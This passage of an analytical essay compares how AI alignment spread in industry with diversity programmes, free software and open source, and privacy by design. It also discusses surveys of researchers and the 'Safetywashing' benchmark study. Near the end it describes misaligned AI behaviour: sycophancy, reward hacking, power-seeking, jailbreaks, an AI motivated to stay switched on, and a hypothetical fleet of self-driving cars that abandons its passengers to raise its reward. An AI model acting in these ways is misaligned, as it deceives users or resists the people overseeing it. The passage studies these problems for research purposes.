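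The results of diversity training also differed between federal contractors and other employers. Among contractors, the odds rose after training by about 11% for white women and 9% for Black men. Among other employers, they fell by about 9% for white women and 11% for Black women. The courses were fairly similar across workplaces, but contractors usually had to put somebody in charge of compliance. Kalev and colleagues think this led contractors' managers to take the training more seriously.

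Later research has mostly supported these findings. In 2017 work covered by Plitmann's review, Dobbin and Kalev found that companies that made the training compulsory for managers had on average 10% fewer Black women in management five years later. They suspect that compulsory courses provoke resentment and that a short course cannot undo lifelong biases. Task forces and managers who oversee hiring and promotion continued to show good results in these studies, probably because people behave differently when they expect to explain their decisions. The gains among federal contractors shrank after the government reduced its inspections.

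Researchers disagree about why companies kept buying programmes that did not work. Edelman regards many of them as symbolic measures that protect employers in court. Dobbin and Kalev reply that employers could not have chosen ineffective programmes on purpose, because they did not know which ones worked. That defence is convincing for the decades before 2006, when there was almost no evidence. It is weaker for companies that continued to require training after that, although their personnel managers may not have known about the research, since few read sociology journals.

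Companies redefined the law's requirements to suit themselves, and the specialists who did this work gained jobs and status. Some of the practices they invented still helped women and Black workers become managers, which is evidence against a purely cynical view of absorption. The "ethics owners" at technology companies in the late 2010s also had to turn outside criticism into procedure, but they had no comparable figures to show which procedures were worth defending.

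### The cuts of 2025

Dobbin wrote in 2009 that personnel experts had "deliberately severed" the link between most of these programmes and the law. Americans tend to distrust government regulation, so he thought redefining the programmes as good business was perhaps the surest way to preserve them. The strategy had worked under Reagan, when large companies opposed his plan to dismantle affirmative action.

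In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 order that required federal contractors to practise affirmative action, and his administration treated many private diversity programmes as illegal discrimination. Meta and Target both announced cuts to their programmes that month. Some employers had already begun to retreat. UCLA Anderson Review had described law firms and banks opening programmes meant for minority recruits to applicants of any race.

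No statute required diversity training or mentoring, so a company that ran these programmes because they were good for business could drop them once they hurt business. A legal basis did not always make a programme safer. Affirmative action plans had the most explicit one, but it came from a president's order, which a later president could cancel. The Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination remained in force because only Congress can repeal a statute. Job advertisements and written evaluations were also unlikely targets, since hardly anyone remembered that they had spread as civil rights measures.

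### Alignment without a law or a head count

Personnel managers and machine learning researchers both restated a demand from outside the company in terms of tools they already used, and ended up deciding much of what it meant in practice. But the personnel managers worked under a law that allowed employees to sue, and employers had to count their managers by race and sex every year. Social scientists could eventually use those counts to discover that committees worked better than diversity training. In the late 2010s, no law required a company to align its models, and no agreed measure could show whether it had. OpenAI could report how often labellers preferred one model's answers to another's, but it had no equivalent of the annual staff count for the dangers that the movement had described in 2014.

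## Free software and open source

The free software movement began in the 1980s. Unlike American civil rights groups, which had a law that employers could not ignore, it had no new law to rely on, so its founder used existing copyright law in a new way. In 1998 some of his allies renamed the movement's software "open source" to make it easier to sell to companies.

### Stallman's aim

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read and edit. Companies often sell only a version that computers can run, and forbid customers to copy it. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, thought this was wrong. In 1983 he announced a plan to write a complete operating system called GNU that everyone could share. He resigned from the lab so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him from sharing it.

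In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) argued that the Golden Rule required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it. Software sellers made each customer promise not to share, so a buyer had to choose between helping a friend and obeying the law. Stallman accepted that programmers would earn less if they could not restrict copying, but he expected them to make a living from teaching, support and custom work.

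His movement later defined free software by four freedoms, which the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers from zero because its authors added the most basic one last:

- Freedom 0 is to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1 is to study the program and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2 is to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3 is to pass on changed versions.

"Free" here refers to liberty, not price. Anyone may sell free software, and a licence that bans commercial use does not qualify as free. The GNU Project gives an ethical reason for the four freedoms. It argues that if users cannot change a program, its developer controls what it does on their computers, which makes the program "an instrument of unjust power". By this argument, even an excellent program is unjust if users cannot change it.

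### How copyleft works

The simplest way to share a program is to give up the copyright. But then a company can improve the program and sell the result with the usual restrictions, and its customers lose the freedoms that the author wanted them to have. Stallman instead kept the copyright and gave everyone permission to use the program, on the main condition that anyone who redistributes it, with or without changes, passes on the same freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that the name "copyleft" reverses "copyright" because the method uses the same law for the opposite purpose.

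The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* reproduces the 1991 version, which Linux still uses. Suppose Ana writes a text editor and publishes it under the GPL. Copyright law stops other people from copying, changing or distributing the editor without Ana's permission, and the GPL grants that permission to everyone.

A company can then run the editor for any purpose and add a spelling checker for its own staff without telling anyone. The main condition applies only if the company distributes its version. It must then license the whole program, including the spelling checker, to everyone under the GPL, and supply the source code or a written offer to provide it. The company may charge for copies but not for the licence. Separate programs on the same disc are exempt.

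Each customer automatically receives a licence from Ana, and the company cannot add restrictions. A customer could legally put the improved editor online for free. If that customer changes the editor and distributes it, the same condition applies again.

The company never signed the GPL and is free to reject it. But only the GPL gives the company permission to distribute Ana's code, so if it rejects the licence, it has no right to sell the editor. If the company breaks the terms, it loses its permission, but customers who follow the terms keep theirs.

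The GNU Project says that copyleft has changed employers' decisions. A programmer may want to share an improvement that the employer would rather sell as a closed product. Once the employer learns that it can legally distribute the improved version only as free software, it usually releases the work instead of throwing it away. The GNU Project is describing its own success, but it gives an important example, the GNU C++ compiler, which it says exists only because of copyleft.

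The licence has gaps. A company that runs a changed program on its own servers and sells access to it is not distributing the program, so it does not have to share the source code. The GNU Project wrote another licence, the AGPL, to cover that case. Some manufacturers also build devices that run only the manufacturer's version of a program. Customers receive the source code and can change it, but cannot run the changed version on the device. Version 3 of the GPL prohibits this, but Linux did not adopt it.

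### A new name for business

By the late 1990s, volunteers around the world had built Linux, an operating system core that people usually ran with GNU programs. Eric Raymond, a programmer and early contributor to Stallman's foundation, explained their methods in an essay, "The Cathedral and the Bazaar". On 22 January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser, and its chief executive credited Raymond's essay as an inspiration.

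Netscape was losing the browser market to Microsoft. Raymond (1999) explains in *The Revenge of the Hackers* that browsers had never earned Netscape more than a small part of its income. Publishing the browser's code therefore put little revenue at risk. Netscape mainly wanted to stop Microsoft from controlling the web's technical standards and shutting out Netscape's more valuable server software.

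Raymond flew to California to help Netscape plan the release. He also met people at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology and AI think tank that had become interested in free software as a way to improve computer security. Its executive director, Christine Peterson, disliked the name "free software". In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson recalls that newcomers assumed "free" referred to the price, and that the explanation usually turned into a conversation about free beer. She came up with "open source software" that week.

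A small group then met at VA Research, a company that sold Linux computers, to discuss which companies to approach. It included Peterson, Raymond, the Linux programmer Todd Anderson and VA's Larry Augustin. Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that the others would listen, so Anderson used the new term while talking about something else. A few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. By the end of the meeting, the group had informally adopted it. Peterson dates the meeting to 5 February, while Raymond and the Open Source Initiative (2006), which grew out of the meeting, give 3 February.

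They also disagree about the motive. Peterson says that nobody raised political objections to the old name. Raymond says that confusion over price was a smaller problem than managers' association of "free software" with communism and hostility to intellectual property. His magazine article *Helping Netscape Make History*, published soon after the meeting, supports his account. In it he wrote that the old term "makes a lot of corporate types nervous" and that there was now a chance to convert business people. Peterson and Raymond may both be right about their own reasons.

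Raymond called the plan a marketing campaign. Engineers had spent years trying to persuade their bosses and had mostly failed, so he would go directly to the chief executives of the largest American companies and the newspapers they read, and talk about reliability, cost and features. Bruce Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative with Raymond, defined open source by adapting guidelines he had drafted for Debian, a free version of Linux. They also planned to register the term so they could take legal action against companies that misused it.

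### Stallman's objection and Raymond's reply

Raymond reported that Stallman would use the new term, "open source", if he could be convinced that its definition was no weaker. But on 16 February, Stallman (1998) opposed it in *It's Still Free Software*. His objection was partly practical, because the term sounds as though it means only that people can see the source code, and some programs with visible code forbid users to change or share it.

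He mainly objected that the name "open source" left out the reason for the software. He granted that talking only about practical benefits had attracted users. But he argued that a company would eventually offer those users a more convenient closed program, and that they would accept it unless they had learned to value freedom for its own sake.

Stallman later illustrated this in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* with two people who come across an excellent closed program. The open source enthusiast is surprised that it could be so good without shared code, and asks for a copy. The free software activist refuses it and supports work on a free replacement. The two behave the same way as long as the free program is also the better one. Stallman's other example is software that stops people from copying films. Some open source supporters wanted to develop it openly to make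 it more reliable, but Stallman thought this would only make it better at restricting its users.

Stallman had complained that open source advocates avoided talking about freedom. In *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, Raymond (1999) replied, "He's right. We do avoid that." He insisted that the two sides differed over tactics, not principles. In the previous fourteen months, journalists who had dismissed free software as a crackpot idea had begun to praise open source, and executives had begun to invest in it. Raymond argued that this would have happened five or ten years earlier if Stallman's way of talking had worked outside the programmers' own culture.

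Adoption followed the change of name, and by July 1998 the database companies Oracle and Informix had announced support for Linux. But Linux was also improving quickly, and the name cannot explain the campaign's greatest success, Netscape's decision, which came before anyone at the meeting had heard the new term. That decision supports a broader version of Raymond's claim, because an essay about engineering results, rather than a manifesto about users' rights, had persuaded Netscape's managers.

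Perens changed sides within about a year. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, he wrote that open source had drawn the world's attention but had "de-emphasized the importance of the freedoms" (Perens, 1999). He had expected the practical argument to come first and the ethical argument to follow, and he feared that Raymond was losing interest in the ethical one. He also complained that companies were already abusing the open source label.

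### What spread

Linux shows how much companies came to rely on software they could not make proprietary. A 2008 Linux Foundation study found that developers working at companies made more than 70% of contributions to the kernel, the central part of the system. The foundation later reported that unpaid developers' share fell from 11.8% in 2014 to 7.7% in 2016, partly because employers kept hiring them.

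Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 14,344 changes to the version released in February 2026, from 2,141 developers and at least 227 employers. Intel's staff made 11.1% of the changes, Google's 7.7% and Red Hat's 5.8%. People known to have no employer made 3.9%. Corbet could not identify an employer for another 9.8%, so even if all of those people were volunteers, less than 14% of the changes would be unpaid work. Companies also employ many of the maintainers who decide what goes in. Meta's staff wrote only 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the approvals that maintainers add to other people's work.

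Copyleft licences lost share to permissive ones, such as the MIT and Apache licences, which let a company put the code into a closed product and keep its improvements secret. Linux Today's *How Open Source Licenses Affect Your Business and Your Developers* cites a count in which the GPL family made up 70% of licences in 2008. Computer Weekly's *Open source licence series* gives figures from WhiteSource, a software company, in which copyleft's share fell from 59% in 2012 to 33% in 2019. WhiteSource attributed the change to open source becoming mainstream and to corporate users finding permissive licences easier.

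RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) estimates that permissive licences overtook copyleft between 2014 and 2017. In one data set, the permissive share reached 82% in 2022 and fell to 73% in 2025, but the recent samples were oddly small and another data set did not show the fall. A few large projects, including Redis and Elastic, have adopted the AGPL after a period under licences that did not count as open source.

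These percentages are rough. Byfield, in *The problem with license trends*, points out that some of the most quoted figures come from firms that serve businesses, which have reason to prefer permissive licences. The figures also depend heavily on the sample. RedMonk found version 2 of the GPL 34 times as common on GitHub, where programmers store code, as in collections of software packaged for use. A falling share can also hide growth. If 70 of 100 projects use the GPL one year and 100 of 200 do a few years later, its share drops from 70% to 50% even though more projects use it. Linux Today reports that the number of GPL projects did rise as their share fell.

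Still, the samples show the same trend, which partly bears out Stallman's fear. Companies did not abandon shared code when closed products competed with it, though he had predicted that users who did not value freedom would. But the condition that protected the next user's freedom became less common as the software spread. Permissively licensed programs are also free software, and the GNU Project regards them as ethical, but their licenses do not stop a company from making its own version unfree.

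### A licence and a research paper

The renaming closely resembles the shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from superintelligence to accidents. In both cases, people who knew a movement well kept its technical work and openly set aside the argument that put outsiders off. Raymond and Amodei both described the disagreement as mainly tactical. Unlike MIRI, which welcomed the 2016 paper, Stallman fought the new name for decades.

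A company that sells a device running a modified Linux has to offer its customers the source code, even if none of its managers has heard of Stallman. Training a model on human feedback creates no such obligation to the researchers who developed the method. Copyright covers the text of their paper and any code they publish, but not the idea, so another company can write its own version. Christiano and colleagues could not have used copyright to require every user of their method to test for deception, even if they had wanted to.

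Alignment researchers also could not simply have borrowed the GPL. It sets conditions on distributing a program but not on running it, because freedom 0 of the free software definition lets anyone run a program for any purpose. A licence that allowed a laboratory to run a model only after safety tests would not be a free software licence.

Losing the original reason also matters more for alignment than for free software. Users of a GPL program have all four freedoms whether or not they care about them. A training method that makes today's models behave well may fail on more capable ones, as MIRI warned in 2016, and engineers who never heard the warning have less reason to check. "Open source" also had a written definition from its first month. The Open Source Initiative has published a list of approved licences since 1999, so anyone can look up whether a licence qualifies, but nobody keeps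 a comparable list of aligned models.

The contrast has limits, because copyleft binds only companies that want a piece of code enough to accept its terms. Linux was too large and useful for most companies to replace, but for many smaller programs they could find a permissively licensed alternative or write their own.

AI companies do impose conditions of this kind on their users, as OpenAI did by hosting GPT-3 itself. With the GPL, volunteers had set the terms for companies.

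## Privacy by design in software companies

Governments set most of the privacy requirements for companies, and engineers had to build them into products. "Privacy by design" means doing this from the start of a project, before anyone has decided what data the product will collect. Of the three older agendas, it is the closest to the daily work of a machine learning team.

### Campaigners and regulators

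In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare turned similar ideas into rules for computer records. According to *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), the committee recommended that organisations tell people how their data is used, let them correct it, and ask them before using it for a second purpose. It also opposed any system of personal records whose existence was secret. Such rules became known as fair information principles, and privacy laws later passed in America and Europe largely build on them.

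Regulators led much of what followed. Ann Cavoukian, the information and privacy commissioner of Ontario, coined "privacy by design" in the 1990s and later set out seven principles. *Privacy by Design* states that organisations should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make the private setting the default, build privacy into a system's design, secure data from collection to deletion, be open about what they do, and keep users' interests central. The remaining principle, "positive-sum, not zero-sum", is that a product can offer both privacy and full functionality. An international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed the approach in 2010.

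When Facebook announced changes to its privacy policy in December 2009, consumer and privacy groups quickly complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In April 2010, Privacy International complained to privacy commissioners about Google, as MacCarthy recounts. In 2015, the alignment movement had no comparable official to complain to.

Rubinstein writes in *Regulating Privacy by Design* that the EU's 1995 data protection directive always required "technical and organizational measures" in the design of systems, but that these provisions proved insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, made the duty more explicit. Article 25 requires organisations to take appropriate measures both when they plan how to process personal data and when they process it. By default, they may process only the data they need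 for each purpose, and they may not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some action.

In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), Lee Bygrave considered Article 25 much stronger than the directive but unclear about methods. Bygrave also thought it was poorly worded for the engineers who would have to carry it out and gave companies too little incentive to implement it.

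### How American law came to centre on notice

In 2000 the FTC called notice the most important of the fair information principles. US policy came to rely on "notice and choice", in which a company explains what it does with data and people decide whether to use its product. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It can easily accuse a company of deception for breaking a promise in its privacy policy, but has a harder time accusing one that disclosed everything in the small print.

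The FTC later brought broader cases, but lawyers continued to write privacy policies with the agency in mind. One told Waldman she did so because "They are the only people who read them." Waldman cites an estimate that reading the policy of every website a person visits would take 244 hours a year.

### What engineers meant by privacy

Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. The published study draws on 40 technologists and lawyers. The technologists had worked for high-tech companies ranging from start-ups to Google and Facebook, and most of the lawyers worked for private law firms.

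Many of the technologists equated privacy with notice. A former Facebook technologist said privacy meant letting people choose between the best possible advertisements and irrelevant ones, an answer that takes tracking for granted. Nine technologists equated privacy with encryption, and several more described it in terms of security. One summed up the view of many colleagues as "if I encrypt the data, it's private". Encryption keeps out people who lack the key, but it doesn't limit what data the company collects or how the company uses it.

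Security suited the engineers because it resembled work they already did and because a break-in is easy to recognise. Users' expectations are much harder to define. Fifteen of the designers found it difficult to take account of users' needs in practice, and one objected that "There is no single user."

The structure of their teams made this worse. Most worked with other engineers, under managers who had also been engineers, and a former Facebook employee said it was easy to go a year without talking to anyone who wasn't an engineer. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined their companies, in one case from a five-minute video. Several in-house lawyers said they waited for designers to come to them, so they never heard about problems the designers had missed.

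Google had a large privacy team whose members were supposed to work within design teams. Former employees described it instead as a separate department that approved products at the end and mainly checked whether anyone could hack them. One remembered a manager announcing that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". By that stage, engineers had already decided what the product would collect, and changing that would have meant redoing their work.

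Some companies did better. At a financial services firm, design teams included a security specialist and a colleague from finance, whose explanation of how people like him used the product changed its design. Engineers at a large technology company whose executives took privacy seriously told Waldman that the company had delayed or cancelled products that did not meet its privacy standards.

### The view from the privacy office

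An earlier study, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), was much more encouraging. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders. These executives treated the law as a minimum and spoke of stewardship and trust. They tried to work out what customers would expect a company to do with their data, regardless of its privacy notice. They recommended appointing a senior privacy officer with access to the chief executive and making each business unit responsible for privacy in its own work.

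The previous such study, from 1994, had found that few of the seven American companies it examined paid any attention to privacy. The privacy officers attributed the change to the FTC, state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, campaigners, and the press. Some of the officers owed their jobs to FTC cases against their employers.

The studies differ largely because the researchers asked different people. Privacy officers know their company's policy, but engineers are better placed to say whether anyone ever mentioned it to them. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed officers whom peers had picked out, so the officers' companies were probably better than average. Waldman's sample included start-ups and people who had left their employers, and Waldman does not claim that it represents designers in general. Bamberger and Mulligan also told Solove, a privacy scholar who interviewed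 them about their later book, that they had spoken to engineers at the same firms, so the contrast is not complete.

Both accounts could be true of a single company. Its privacy officer may sincerely want to earn customers' trust while its engineers hear only about encryption, which would be decoupling even though nobody intended it. Neither study measured whether the companies' products were any better for users.

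### Ten incidents at Google and Facebook

Rubinstein and Nathan Good, a design researcher, asked whether "privacy engineering and usability principles" could have prevented ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook (Schwartz, 2012). They concluded that all ten might have been avoided. In their view, the main obstacle was competing business aims rather than a lack of design guidelines.

One of the ten was Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in February 2010. Buzz chose people for each user to follow from those the user emailed and chatted with most, and showed the list on the user's public profile unless the user opted out. In a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner pointed out that someone's correspondents might include a mother, a doctor and a lover, who might not know about one another.

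The 1973 committee's rule on second uses would have required Google to ask people before turning their email contacts into a social network. Cavoukian's rule on defaults would have kept each user's list private until that user chose to publish it, and Article 25 now contains almost the same rule. Encryption would not have helped, because Google published the lists itself, and a longer privacy policy would have done little, since hardly anyone would have read it.

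Either rule would have made the social network less appealing at first, however, because users who had to add contacts one by one would have started with an empty page. Cavoukian's positive-sum principle is little help here, because it assumes designers can avoid such conflicts between privacy and appeal. The principles would have prevented the incident only if somebody at Google had been willing and able to launch a less lively product.

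In 2006 Facebook launched News Feed, which gathered updates from friends' separate pages into a single stream. Nobody gained access to anything new, but many users felt exposed. *Bridging the Gap Between Privacy and Design* (Mulligan and King, 2012) found that regulators' main theory of privacy, which treats it as individual control, did little to explain these complaints. An engineer who checked only who had permission to see each update would have found nothing wrong. Facebook might have discovered the problem by trying the feature on a few users first.

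The table applies the same test to these two products and to three apps that Waldman criticises.

| Product | What happened | Would better security have prevented it? | Would collecting or showing less have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Buzz | It published users' frequent contacts | No | Yes |
| Facebook News Feed | It gathered existing updates into one stream | No | Only by limiting the feed itself |
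| Snapchat, until October 2013 | It stored "disappearing" videos where recipients could find and copy them | Largely | No, because the sender had chosen to send the video |
| Pokémon Go, first version | It gained full access to players' Google accounts | No | Yes |
| Uber | It could recognise a phone after the owner had deleted the app | No | Yes, but Uber would have lost a check on drivers with fake accounts |

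Security, which many of Waldman's engineers equated with privacy, would have dealt with only one of the five. These are notorious cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about products in general. The test is also easier than the real task, because Rubinstein and Good knew which features had caused trouble, while a design team has to spot a troublesome feature among many harmless ones before launch.

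### Collecting less data

Privacy researchers Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) that Cavoukian's principles were too vague for engineers to apply. An engineer told to embed privacy in a design still doesn't know what to build. Cavoukian had offered the principles partly as a basis for more detailed criteria, but someone still had to write them. Gürses and colleagues proposed starting with data minimisation, which means working out exactly what a system has to do, then designing it to use as little personal data as possible.

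One of their examples was a road toll that depends on where and when people drive. The obvious design sends every car's position to a central computer, which calculates the bills and ends up with a record of everyone's movements. In the alternative, a box in the car does the calculation. If someone drives 40 km on city roads at 10 cents per kilometre and 200 km on motorways at 3 cents, the box reports a total of €10 (€4 + €6), which many different journeys would also produce.

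To deter cheating, the box also sends a cryptographically sealed record of each charge that it cannot alter afterwards. If a roadside camera photographs the car on a bridge at 9.05, the toll authority can have the box unseal the charge for that moment. The authority can then check the price without seeing the rest of the journey.

Engineers can build and test data minimisation, which makes it a great improvement on "respect for user privacy". But it works best when a company needs only the result of a calculation. A company that sells targeted advertising wants the data itself, and minimisation would not have alerted Facebook to the trouble with News Feed. It also favours the privacy problems that cryptography can solve.

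Companies have since created the specialist job of privacy engineer for this work, but its boundaries are unclear. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States and found that their responsibilities, required skills and place in the organisation varied widely.

### What the law added

In both privacy and alignment, the ideas closest to engineers' existing skills spread most easily. Software engineers took up encryption more readily than questions about what users expected. Machine learning engineers adopted training on human comparisons but were slower to ask whether a capable system would resist correction. Faculty similarly replaced alignment with four headings its data scientists could work on, including privacy.

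Regulators also pushed companies to protect privacy, and this seems to have made a difference when they were strict. Waldman found that engineers at companies under demanding FTC orders could describe specific ways they built privacy into products. One said that nobody wanted to be responsible "for that happening again". Engineers were much vaguer at companies where an order had led only to a fine or one or two new hires. Google was under an FTC order, yet many of its current and former engineers described its privacy procedures as weak. This evidence comes from a small number of interviews, and the companies may have differed in other ways.

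Private lawsuits did much less for privacy in the United States than they had for civil rights. Courts usually dismissed privacy suits because the plaintiffs could not show that a leak or broken promise had cost them money. Waldman contrasts this with car safety, where lawsuits by injured people pushed manufacturers to improve fuel tanks, seat belts and doors.

Companies also decided for themselves what vague privacy duties required, as American employers had done with civil rights law. Grover's *Encoding Privacy* cites research that found symbolic compliance had weakened both the GDPR and California's privacy law.

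Even so, Waldman reports in *Industry Unbound* that companies have hired thousands of privacy professionals, lawyers and data protection officers. When a product manager objects to a safer default, these staff can cite the fine for breaching Article 25, which is up to €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In 2019, an alignment researcher who wanted to delay a product could not cite a comparable penalty.

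## How much of the original concern reached practice

By 2020, alignment had reached company research blogs, Microsoft's security guidance and, through the firm Faculty, consulting. Between April and June of that year, two groups of researchers complained that the concern behind it had still barely reached the people who built AI.

### Two complaints from 2020

Andrew Critch, formerly of MIRI, and David Krueger made one of the complaints in their 2020 paper *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They reported that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. This was slightly unfair to MIRI, whose 2014 agenda had at least raised the subject.

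Critch and Krueger offered several explanations. Human survival involves so many people that no single researcher can easily take it on. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and sensational reporting deterred some academics. Most research that might help to prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain their work in terms of those problems, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done. Critch and Krueger welcomed this overlap, but warned that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones could produce "a false sense of security".

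Two months earlier, in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) had asked, "why aren't we scared?" They wrote that AI practitioners either did not know about the alignment problem or did not seem to care. They attributed this partly to the problem seeming to require a kind of machine whose arrival nobody could date, and partly to the alignment literature treating very different failures as one. They used the term strategic misalignment for a system that changes the world during training in order to raise its reward. A film recommender that leads people to binge does not fit this definition, because the habit appeared only after its release. They argued that if every unforeseen effect counted as misalignment, emissions from car engines would count too, and the concept would be useless.

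One example of strategic misalignment is a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on the road. The cars are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and staying close to the legal speed, but the designers forgot to reward carrying people. One day all the cars stop, and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the legal speed.

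Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, under their definitions, a system that learns only from a fixed set of data cannot be strategically misaligned. This gave engineers a usable test of which products to worry about. The test also classed most machine learning products of 2020 as safe, regardless of their effects on users.

Both groups were describing their own field from experience. Neither had asked practitioners what they knew or believed.

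### What researchers told surveys

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a survey about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. According to the results Critch and Krueger quote, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Forty-eight percent said society should give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, while 12% wanted less.

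Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023. 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those invited, and their median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was again 5%. With response rates this low, the true figures could be quite different. For example, researchers who find the subject silly may be less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

Still, these answers suggest the polite indifference that Krueger remembered from conferences, rather than ignorance of the danger.

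Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that covered their concerns about AI and their knowledge of safety concepts. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with nearly any goal would have reason to stay switched on. The least worried respondents tended to know the fewest safety concepts. Field saw this as a reason to explain the basics better, but it could also mean that people who already worry about AI read more about it. The sample is too small to represent the profession.

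Even so, the term "reward hacking" spread much faster than "instrumental convergence". Microsoft's security guidance included "reward hacking" three years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Instrumental convergence was a central step in the 2014 argument, but eleven years later most of Field's experts did not recognise the term.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Companies often report progress on safety through benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these scores measure anything beyond a model's general ability. The criticism came from inside the field, as many of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety.

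Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between them. Principal component analysis, a standard method, finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum accounted for 71% of the variation, and the researchers used it as each model's capabilities score.

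They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. If no models tie, the measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four of them have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and exactly reversed rankings would give −100%.

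Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with the capabilities score is therefore much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to score worse.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
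|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
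| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely. These included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how much people like a model's answers, the sense of alignment OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The correlation was even stronger for natural adversarial examples, an entry on Microsoft's list of failures. Image classifiers' scores on a standard set of these examples had a 98% correlation with ordinary accuracy.

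If a benchmark correlates this strongly with capability, a company can expect to raise its score just by training a larger model. When the company then cites TruthfulQA to call that model its most truthful yet, customers learn little except that the model is more capable than the last one.

Measures of calibration show how this can happen. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The popular Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A model that is always 100% sure and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.05. Ren and colleagues found a 96% correlation between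 language models' Brier scores and their accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure that isolates calibration.

A property can matter even when the correlation is high, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods. A particular safety technique may also have had an effect, which researchers can test by comparing the same model with and without it, as OpenAI roughly did when it compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 at the same size. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons can work, but think that researchers and companies soon stop taking this precaution once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind, which used part of a bias test as a safety measure although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

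The correlation also does not establish a cause. Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which would raise both scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlations were similar among models not yet trained for chat, at 70% for TruthfulQA and 64% for MT-Bench.

A low correlation is no guarantee of quality either. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero.

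Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. The arguments they labelled "dubious" included Russell's claim that a system will often push anything left out of its objective to an extreme. Their correlations do not support so strong a conclusion. No benchmark in the study tested whether a model would interfere with its own off switch, so the results cannot show that Russell was wrong. They do show that the tests known as alignment benchmarks had little to do with his concern.

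The negative results partly support the older concern. If more capable models are more likely to tell users what they want to hear, then progress in capability makes at least one fault worse. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern.

### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They put each paper in the category that fit it best.

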